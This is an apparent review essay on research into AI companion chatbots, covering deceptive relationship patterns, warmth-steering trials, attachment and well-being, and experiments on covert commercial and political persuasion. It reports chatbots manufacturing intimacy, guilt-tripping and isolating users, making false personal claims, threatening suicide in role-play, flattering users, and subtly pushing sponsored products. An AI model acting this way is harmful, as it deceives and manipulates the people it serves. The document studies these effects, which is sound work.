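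Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe seven types. A chatbot may:

- bait the user into arguments
- isolate her from other people
- manufacture intimacy
- coax her endlessly to continue
- ask her to care for it
- validate her excessively
- make her doubt her own judgement

They draw on interviews and chats with people in AI romances, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI. For each type, they suggest how a provider could profit. Some of these suggestions are based on users' accounts, such as the arguments that ran into a paywall. Others are conjectures, such as an advertisement for a premium companion that shares its deepest secrets.

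The interviews show that these patterns can feel like obligations. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another young person, quoted by Hiniker and colleagues, sometimes dealt with such pleas by pressing the button for a new reply, then felt bad for erasing what the companion had said. These reactions are closer to guilt than anything in the Jessie experiment, and come from people who know their companions much better.

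Some participants also described a change in how they saw the companion. One Replika user told the chatbot she was worried about ending up alone, and its reassurances included "you have me". She said she then came to see it as more like a person, when before it had been "more like a tool". When she later decided to delete the app, its farewell made her second-guess the decision. Her account seems closer to a changed preference than the 82 extra seconds do, but it is one person's recollection, and she might have grown attached without being told "you have me".

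It can also be hard to tell whether users are acting against their own interests, as the definition requires. One autistic participant had a companion that claimed to be autistic too, and to have had trouble with its family similar to his. These claims were false, and they strengthened a bond he was paying for, but he thought the $40 was well spent because the conversations helped his mental health.

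Chen and Hiniker studied sixteen people, too few to show how common any of this is. They recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share.

### Company policy or role-play?

A provider decides whether its app has a virtual currency, relationship levels or a daily message limit. A character's messages are harder to trace, because they may come from the model's training, the provider's instructions, a description written by another user, or the scene the user has set up. In the five-app study, researchers attributed 67 of the 171 instances of humanlike design to the interface and 84 to text or other content from the model. They could not classify the remaining 20.

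The most alarming case in Chen and Hiniker's study involved a user-made character on Character.AI. A 21-year-old woman began a romance with the character, which was based on a figure with a mental illness from a book she didn't know. He became possessive, and when she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. The company need not have planned any of this, since the model may have been playing the part it was given.

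Role-play could also account for some of the manipulative goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues chose characters at random from the popular ones displayed on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. If users enjoy stories about jealous lovers, some popular characters will be jealous lovers, and grabbing someone by the arm fits that role. Linky has a category for obsessive, possessive partners.

User-made characters can't be the whole explanation, though. Replika offers one companion of its own rather than characters made by other users, and it used the tactics slightly more often than Character.AI did. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training or from developers' instructions, and whether designers know how common it is. Hiniker and colleagues think such patterns could be a by-product of training.

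Even when a provider hasn't written a character, it usually decides which characters to promote and what they may do, and it sets the prices. In the BIMOBIMO case, the model may have generated the quarrels without being told to, but the provider set the message limit that made them profitable. If the characters started more quarrels as users approached the limit, that would be some evidence that the provider intended the quarrels and the limit to work together.

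## Does regular use change what people want?

A chatbot may keep a user talking for an extra minute by promising "one more thing" without changing what she wants. Two teams have used randomised trials to look for more lasting changes in what users want. Both studied general models, not commercial companion apps.

### Four weeks with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults and paid them to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the same model. The versions differed in relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user.

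To set the strength, the researchers altered the model's internal calculations instead of giving it instructions. A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a cool, formal one. From these they trained a "steering vector", a single list of numbers. Adding it at one of the middle layers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cool ones more likely. If $h$ is the model's normal list of numbers at that layer and $v$ is the steering vector, the altered list is

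$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and people on a dose of 0 got the ordinary model.

This method makes it hard for users to change a chatbot's manner by asking. In a test with simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through, models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But the steered model's score on a test of flattery and undue agreement rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. People who got a warm version therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

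The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about their feelings and personal lives, and the other half to debate British policy. In a separate random split, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and the rest had one that started afresh each day.

### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but in some addictions people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of this pattern.

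Participants rated how much they liked the AI after every chat. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the other half came from people who were given a relationship-avoiding version and grew to like it more. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful at any stage.

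The researchers measured wanting through what they call separation distress, asking people every week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Over the month, this distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also steeper at higher doses.

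At the start and end of the month, participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After adjusting for their first ratings, those who had used a warm version ended 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had used a cold one. Talking about personal matters instead of policy added 7.5 points. These results are the trial's most direct evidence of a changed preference, because the question was about AI companionship in general, not the chatbot participants had just used.

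Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the strongest version. Kirk and colleagues compare that version to a robot that looks almost human and makes people uneasy. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like their Llama at a dose of about 0.3. A company that tunes its chatbot to be as appealing as possible could therefore end up near the dose that produces the most attachment, even if it wasn't aiming for that. But if it relies on ratings from first conversations, it will overestimate how engaging people find the chatbot after a month.

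Memory had little effect on most outcomes and none on how much people liked their chatbot, although they could easily tell whether it remembered them. Those whose chatbot did remember them saw it as slightly more of a friend. A warm manner may already give people much of the feeling of being known. When the chatbot had no memory, participants with a warm version thought it remembered more than participants with a cold version did.

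Over the month, warm chatbots made no detectable difference to people's depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being compared with cold ones. They lifted people's mood slightly more straight after a chat, but this effect faded over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest this reflects a missed benefit rather than direct harm, because the policy group seems to have improved while the other group stayed the same.

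### How solid is the split?

Averages can hide the people who matter most for this question, so Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That is a strong phrase for what they measured, because they sorted people only by the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in liking counts the same as a large one. The pattern was also common among people with cold chatbots. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show it. Working back from their figures, the share was about 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. The difference was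 bigger when a warm version was combined with personal conversations, which is closest to real companionship. About 27% of that group showed the pattern, compared with 18% of those who debated policy with a cold version.

The rise in separation distress has another possible explanation. Most of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, along with a paid daily routine that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Sadness at the end of a pleasant month is different from a growing urge to have more. (The warm and cold groups faced the same ending, however, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.)

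The 5.83 points are also a difference between warm and cold versions, so warm chatbots may have made people want companionship more, or cold ones may have put them off. To see what regular use does, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study of 1,506 people who had one session with the AI and answered questions again about a month later. By then, a single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on the desire for companionship. People who had chatted for a month reported more desire overall than people who had chatted once.

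The comparison between a month and a single session is much weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People who sign up for a month of daily AI chats may already be keener on AI. The single-session group gave its rating only at the end, so nobody can check whether the two groups' ratings were similar at the start.

Dropout is less of a worry, because about 91% of the people who started the month-long trial finished it, and dropout was similar across versions. But participants were paid to come back, so we can't infer what they wanted from their return. The best behavioural evidence comes from the end of the trial, when the researchers told participants that the servers were about to close and let them either stop or say goodbye to their AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and they reported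 far more separation distress than those who didn't. On average, though, warm versions got no more goodbyes than cold ones, because people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye fairly often, probably in part out of politeness.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

Kirk and colleagues asked people how much they wanted AI companionship, but not what they would give up for it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) made people choose between AI and human company.

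In two near-identical experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the AI and human partners got matching instructions to be supportive. After five minutes of texting, participants chose whether they would want to talk to an AI companion or a human stranger next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

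Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, the effect of an earlier experience or choice on later ones. Most participants preferred AI before they talked to anyone, so the gap of nearly 25 points does not by itself show that five minutes with AI makes people prefer it. The numbers in each group allow a comparison of preferences before and after the conversation.

| Partner | Chose AI before the chat | Chose AI for next time | Change (points) |
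|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human and then wanted to do so again. The two questions differed a little in wording, so the changes are approximate. If the word "stranger" in the second question made humans less appealing, the AI chat had even less effect than the table suggests.

People's beliefs moved in a similar way. Before the chat, they expected strangers to be much more judgmental than AI. Those who then talked to a stranger rated that person more than a point less judgmental on a seven-point scale. So one thing that keeps people choosing AI may be a fear of other people that they rarely get to test. This is also a form of path dependence, and it requires no manipulation. It helps a provider because its chatbot is always available, even when a willing human listener isn't.

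The experiment put the human listeners at a disadvantage. They were strangers doing a paid survey, and they wrote about 15 words per message against the AI's 57. A friend or sister might have done far better, or worse if the participant feared her judgment more. Participants also made their second choice minutes after the first conversation, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a recent impression may not last. Some participants who didn't get the partner they asked for may have then asked for the opposite, hoping to get the one they wanted.

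Participants didn't have to find AI better than a person to choose it again. They generally rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI, although an automated analysis found its replies equally empathetic whether or not they had. But even among people who had asked for a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose AI next time than those who got a human.

### A month of ChatGPT

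Shi and colleagues also report an earlier and longer trial, run with OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. They could pick more than one answer, so they could add AI and still choose humans.

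Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The topic of conversation made a large difference.

| Topic of conversation | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

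Using ChatGPT every day for a month did not by itself make people want to confide in it. The preferences of people in the non-personal group hardly changed. People in the open-ended group could use ChatGPT as they pleased. Only about 10% of their conversations were mainly about emotional support, against 43% in the personal group, but their preference for AI rose by nearly as much. It may not take many personal conversations for people to consider confiding in AI. The fall in the open-ended group's preference for humans was smaller, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from the change in the non-personal group.

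The trial had no group that went without AI, so some of the overall rise could come from other events that month or from people answering the same question twice. The comparison between topics largely avoids this problem, since every group answered the same questions over the same month.

Dropout is a bigger concern here than in the British trial. The researchers analysed 981 (39%) of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Their reasons for removing others included missed surveys or daily tasks and too little use of the chatbot. People who found daily conversations with ChatGPT tedious were presumably more likely to drop out. On day one, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment should have produced a smaller gap. One possible reason for the gap is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group.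 Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences and still found a clear effect of topic, but adjustment can't fully correct for the loss of people who left.

Even in the personal group, 72% said at the end that they would still choose a human. These results are survey answers, and nobody checked whether participants phoned their friends less.

People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings, or expressed affection or empathy, were more likely to choose AI afterwards and less likely to choose a human, even after accounting for their first answers and assigned topic. This doesn't establish that warmth caused the change, because people who brought more problems to the chatbot would have drawn more sympathy from it and may have been moving towards AI anyway. Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence on warmth because they assigned warmth at random.

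### Learned or steered?

People may choose AI more often after using it simply because they have found that it is better at listening than they expected. In that case, they would have learned something about AI without anyone shaping their preferences.

Much of what Shi and colleagues found fits this account. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating it about as highly as those who had preferred AI did at the start. People also revised their view of strangers, which suggests that they were learning about both options rather than being charmed by the chatbot. A month of non-personal chats didn't change their choice of confidant, as we would expect if people learn from experience.

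The results of the four-week British trial are harder to explain as people simply learning how good the AI is. People found warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful, but the warm ones left them wanting more companionship. Separation distress rose while people's sense of being understood fell. If learning were all that was happening, people would presumably want the AI less as they felt less understood by it.

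A defender of the learning account could fairly reply that companionship is supposed to be pleasant, and the warm chatbots were still more engaging than the cold ones at the end. People who got a cold version may have reasonably learned that AI is dull company. On this view, the 5.83 points reflect the two groups' different experiences, and nobody's underlying tastes have changed.

However, some of what people took away from the warm versions was probably unfounded belief. After a month with one, they were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though most still doubted it. The warm and cold versions were the same model with one list of numbers added or subtracted, so the friendlier manner was not a good reason to believe the AI was conscious. If someone wants a companion because she has come to believe that it has feelings, her preference reflects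 misinformation more than a new taste.

An experiment could better separate learning from a change in what people want. Researchers could have some people talk with a chatbot for a month and others read a month of someone else's conversations with it. If reading changed people's choices as much as talking did, information would explain most of the shift. At the end, researchers could also correct people's beliefs about how the chatbot produces its sympathy and see who still wanted it. The evidence so far suggests the five-minute result is mostly learning, much of it about strangers. The month-long results probably mix learning with some change in wants, though the part that looks like steering is small.

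### From one chatbot to the next

Most participants in both sets of experiments were not regular users of companion apps. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied regular users in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, then invited some of them to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain new chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to listen and respond as an AI companion.

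How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot, a plain chatbot that was new to them. They viewed the two differently at first, but from the third week their perceptions of Study Bot began to resemble their perceptions of their companion. A relationship with one chatbot may therefore make it easier to form a relationship with another. That would fit the rise in demand for AI companionship in general that Kirk and colleagues found. It would also benefit the whole industry more than any one provider, because users who can feel at home with a new chatbot in three weeks are not very locked in to their old one.

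But a simpler explanation may be that some people give every chatbot high ratings, and would have done so before they used Replika. The study had no comparison group of people without a companion. About a quarter of the 110 people who started it had also dropped out by the fourth week, and those who didn't like Study Bot had the least reason to stay.

### Disclosure and well-being

Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to well-being over a month, and a survey of real companion users gives some reason for concern. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and analysed chats that 237 of them donated.

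Across the whole survey, more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. The companionship result held whether the researchers relied on people's stated purpose, their descriptions of the relationship or their chats. Among people who said companionship was their main purpose, the link to lower well-being was stronger for those more willing to tell the chatbot about themselves. Stanford University (2026), where several of the researchers work, calls this striking because opening up usually has the opposite effect between people. Zhang compares chatbot companionship to a "social snack".

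The disclosure result comes from a small group, the roughly 130 participants (about 12%) who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead included everyone who described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner, about half the sample, the effect of disclosure was no longer clear.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is also unclear. Of the most revealing conversations, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. People in that state already have low well-being, which may be why they confide in a chatbot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is therefore one possible reading of the survey. But companionship use didn't reduce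 the gap in well-being between people with small and large social circles, which makes it less likely that companions make up for a lack of friends.

The British trial gives some experimental support for a cycle of disclosure, though not for harm. People assigned to discuss personal topics became more comfortable sharing private thoughts than those who debated policy, and the difference more than doubled over the month. They also relied on the AI more.

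### Attachment, dependence or addiction?

Calling users "attached" or "addicted" suggests that they no longer fully control how much they want a companion. The evidence is better for attachment than for addiction, but how good it is depends on how strictly one defines "attachment".

In the classic psychological sense, a person is attached to someone who serves as a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore the world. The attached person seeks closeness to them and is distressed when they part. *Human-AI attachment*, a review of research on intimate relationships with AI, describes a dispute over whether chatbot studies should meet this whole standard. Kirk and colleagues' main measure covers only distress at parting. Their questions about reliance, which included whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, come close to the idea of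 a safe haven. The trial did not test whether the AI helped people face the world with more confidence.

De Freitas, who led the audit of goodbyes in companion apps, goes further. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they offer constant access and affirmation with little risk of rejection, according to Harvard's D3 research institute. In one study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This is reason to expect stronger attachment in companion apps than in the trials with general models. It doesn't show that the app caused the closeness, since people who want a close companion are more likely to download Replika.

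To be addicted to a chatbot, a person would have to keep using it despite real harm, or lose control over her use. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, reports that some people are developing addictive patterns that affect their daily lives, and that the chatbots' design may be partly responsible. Shen (2026), the lead researcher, acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning to call this addiction, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when people lose an AI companion or a company alters it, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

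It is hard to tell whether regular use changes what people want, largely because of poor measurement. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often use "addiction", "dependence" and "reliance" interchangeably. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and more than half drew on students. People who were lonely or anxiously attached tended to be more emotionally dependent on AI, but a one-off survey can't show which came first.

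*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some questionnaires may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. For example, a programmer who misses ChatGPT as a tool and a widower who misses Replika's company may both get restless during an outage, so a questionnaire about craving and withdrawal could give them the same score.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a recent editorial, proposes a more useful distinction, between the strength of a bond and a person's difficulty adapting when that bond changes, for instance when a company replaces the model behind a companion. Someone might be deeply fond of her companion and still cope well without it. The editorial hypothesizes that inflexibility about one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life better than general dependence on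 AI does. This is still a proposal, and testing it would require following users through such a change.

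## Can a chatbot steer what people buy, and does trust make it easier?

Companion apps sell mostly through menus and payment screens, but a chatbot can also sell through its recommendations. A user who asks for something to read on the train may get an honest suggestion or one that a publisher has paid for, and she would have trouble telling which. Researchers have measured how well this steering works when people use a shopping chatbot that is new to them. It is much less clear whether it works better with a chatbot they have grown fond of.

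### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", but didn't tell participants. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a shopping chatbot running on one of five leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2).

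The chatbot had four versions. The mildest showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three were instructed to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these came with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title, and another was instructed to hide what it was doing.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (points) |
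|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a definition of commercial influence that helps in reading these numbers. If $x$ is the promoted product, $u$ the user's preferences, $c$ the situation and $\pi$ whatever someone does to the system for commercial reasons, then

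$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

An intervention's influence is how much it changes the chance that the system recommends a product or the user selects it. It is usually hard to know what would have happened without the intervention. In the book experiment, however, sponsorship was random, so people choosing without any promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The persuasive chatbot's influence was therefore about 41 percentage points, and the search page's was about 2.

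Talking to a chatbot did little by itself to make people choose sponsored books. When the chatbot only put those books first, people chose them about as often as people using search did. They chose them more often when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and this effect was about the same with all five models.

The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but they also talked down the competition. They were much more likely to attach caveats to unsponsored books, and often gave them only a flat description. Where a chatbot did more of this, people were more likely to pick a sponsored book. Tailoring the pitch to the reader also went with more sponsored choices, but general enthusiasm did not, perhaps because almost every pitch had it. (These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to people who were already easy to persuade.)

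### Who noticed?

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly enthusiastic persuader noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Telling the chatbot to be subtle roughly halved both its influence and the detection score, so a company that wanted to hide its steering would lose some sales.

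The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so a label evidently does little to weaken a good sales pitch. This comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the labelled version ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The labelled group had a low detection score, but that doesn't mean people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that they may have seen that a book was sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments for it.

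*You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) also reports that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. That is weaker evidence than a count of actual choices, because people often misjudge what influenced them.

### Did people come to want the book?

A chatbot can steer a choice without changing what someone wants. Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued the books they had chosen by offering each person a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. If roughly 35% had kept it at first, the drop equals about one in seven of those people.

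Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since most people who had kept a book still wanted it after learning about the steering. They may be right. Someone who reads a persuasive description of a novel and pictures herself reading it may come to want it, and may still want it after learning why the chatbot brought it up. The choice has then become her own, at least in the sense that she stands by it knowing how it came about.

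But people also had very little reason to reconsider. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar, and in a pilot nearly everyone gave theirs up for two. People who value a book at around a dollar don't seem to feel strongly about it, whether or not a chatbot steered them. They also could only keep the book or take the dollar, not swap it for another, so the second decision couldn't show whether they wished they had picked a different one.

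Even the five-point drop is hard to interpret. Among people whose chatbot had only shown sponsored books first, the share keeping their book fell by 3.2 points, although that chatbot had steered very few of them. Some people may have been reacting to learning that a chatbot had tried to promote something, whatever they had chosen. People who kept a sponsored book might also have still believed an embellished description of it, because the debriefing identified the sponsored books but didn't correct their descriptions.

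### What the book experiment leaves out

People in the study were choosing a cheap book that they expected to get for free, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. Someone buying a laptop with her own money would probably read some reviews first. But a real advertiser would try to match products to people instead of promoting books at random, which could make the steering stronger.

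The models were also following instructions to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots do this unprompted. However, chatbots do seem to favour a company's interests quite readily. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where a company's incentives conflict with the user's welfare, and found that most favoured the company in many of them. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time even though it cost almost twice as much. These tests had no human buyers, so they don't show whether anyone would take the advice.

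Participants had only just started using the chatbot, which is the most important limit on applying the findings to companion AI. The median session, including surveys, took about 11 minutes. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could either build trust and strengthen the effect or make people more sceptical.

### What could a companion add?

Suppose a woman has told her companion AI over several months that she sleeps badly, worries about money and misses her sister. If it then recommends a mattress, it has advantages the book-selling chatbot lacked. She may trust it, and it may have a record of what she has said, including needs she would never type into a shop's search box.

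Researchers have good reasons to expect trust to matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of warmth and personal context in chatbots, draws on earlier work in which trust helps to explain both why people change their minds and why they rely on advice. But trust can also make it more damaging when users discover a commercial motive. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that clear signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products recommended by AI, compared with products recommended by humans. People might lose more trust in a companion that had seemed to be on their side than in a shop assistant, whom they expect to sell.

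The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about a person makes them easier to persuade. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which marketing messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities made them willing to pay more. It also describes a study of political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to individuals had only a small effect. Neither used the kind of information that someone reveals to a companion AI over months.

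Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions, a profile of them from a questionnaire, or no prior information about them. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, which fits the earlier British finding that memory added little to attachment. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. So memory may matter less for creating a bond than for what a provider can do with it, though the experiment didn't involve selling anything.

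### Avatars and voices

A companion with a face and a voice may seem more like a person. Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether it would also be more persuasive.

The more relevant study, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), tested a chatbot that promoted products with less packaging. 576 Americans chose between pairs of equally priced snacks, shampoos, soaps and fruit in two rounds. Between rounds, some typed to a text chatbot about sustainability, others spoke aloud about it with an animated character (a beluga whale, a likeness of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman), and a control group had no conversation.

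All four characters led people to choose more low-packaging products, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 more out of four than the control group chose. The text chatbot had no effect, though it could draw on the same facts. Unlike the chatbot, the characters had a face, a voice and live speech, but we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

Trust doesn't seem to explain the result. People rated the unnamed woman and the text chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 on a seven-point scale, but only the woman changed what they chose. The Thunberg character had the largest effect on choices, and credibility accounted for almost none of it. Credibility was linked to choices only for the whale. Because people gave their ratings after the conversation, they may have found the whale more credible because it had already persuaded them.

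This is also one of the few studies to follow product preferences over time. About half the participants returned two months later. Those who had talked to the whale still chose more of the greener products than the control group, by an average of about two-thirds of a product, while the other groups no longer differed clearly from the control group. One person in the whale group, who said they now thought about refilling things when shopping, wrote, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did." Some participants had talked to their character again in between, though, so the later result doesn't come from a single conversation. The whale also didn't clearly outperform the other characters combined. Nobody bought anything in the experiment, so choosing the greener shampoo cost participants nothing.

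The other experiment was not about shopping, but it helps distinguish a pleasant conversation from a persuasive one. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 British adults, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. When the model maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved towards that view by about one point on an 11-point scale. When it maintained the opposite, they moved the other way by about 0.4 points.

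The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in most of the conversations. People found these conversations more agreeable and more persuasive, but they hadn't changed their minds any more than people in the other conversations had. This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because very few conversations lacked it. The result does suggest that users can't easily judge from how a conversation felt whether it influenced them. The experiment had no typed version for comparison, so it can't show whether speaking aloud had any additional effect.

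### Twelve weeks with one chatbot

The closest thing to a test of familiarity is a long experiment on political views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and studied 3,160 American voters who used it. For the first four weeks everyone used the normal version, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some voters outside that group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject with a chatbot built into a survey.

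Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation, with a chatbot that people had not spent weeks getting to know, moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The familiar assistant was at a disadvantage because it seldom got the chance to argue. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it. When it did come up, the assistant usually gave it a sentence or two. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect right afterwards, while it was still fresh. But even after allowing for people who never heard the argument, they estimated the covert version's effect at only 0.068 standard deviations.

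People moved by 0.060 standard deviations if they had trusted the assistant before the covert arguments began, and by 0.021 if they had not. The difference is consistent with trust helping persuasion, but it could easily be chance. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so people who trusted the assistant may have been easier to persuade in general. The covert arguments had a commercial drawback too, because people who got them were a little more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and a little less inclined to keep using it.

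A trusted companion could still sell things. People rarely raise basic income with a chatbot, but they do ask what to buy. When a user asks for help choosing headphones, the chatbot can give a long, detailed recommendation, which is closer to the open conversation than to the covert remarks. She also probably has weaker views about headphones than about government policy.

The effects of a conversation can outlast it. In another part of the same study, people discussed social media with the assistant, which either gave them a balanced account or promoted it. The positive version made their views more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found shifts in moral judgments two weeks after a conversation, but it had only about 50 participants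 and the result was barely statistically significant.

None of these experiments tested a companion that people had known for a long time, and no published purchase experiment appears to have done so. Even De Freitas and colleagues, who studied companions, compared only five and fifteen minutes of acquaintance. A better test would recruit people who had talked to the same companion for months, then randomly have either that companion or an unfamiliar chatbot recommend the same product. Participants would spend their own money. Researchers could also ask again some weeks later, when neither chatbot was promoting the product, to see whether people had come to want it.

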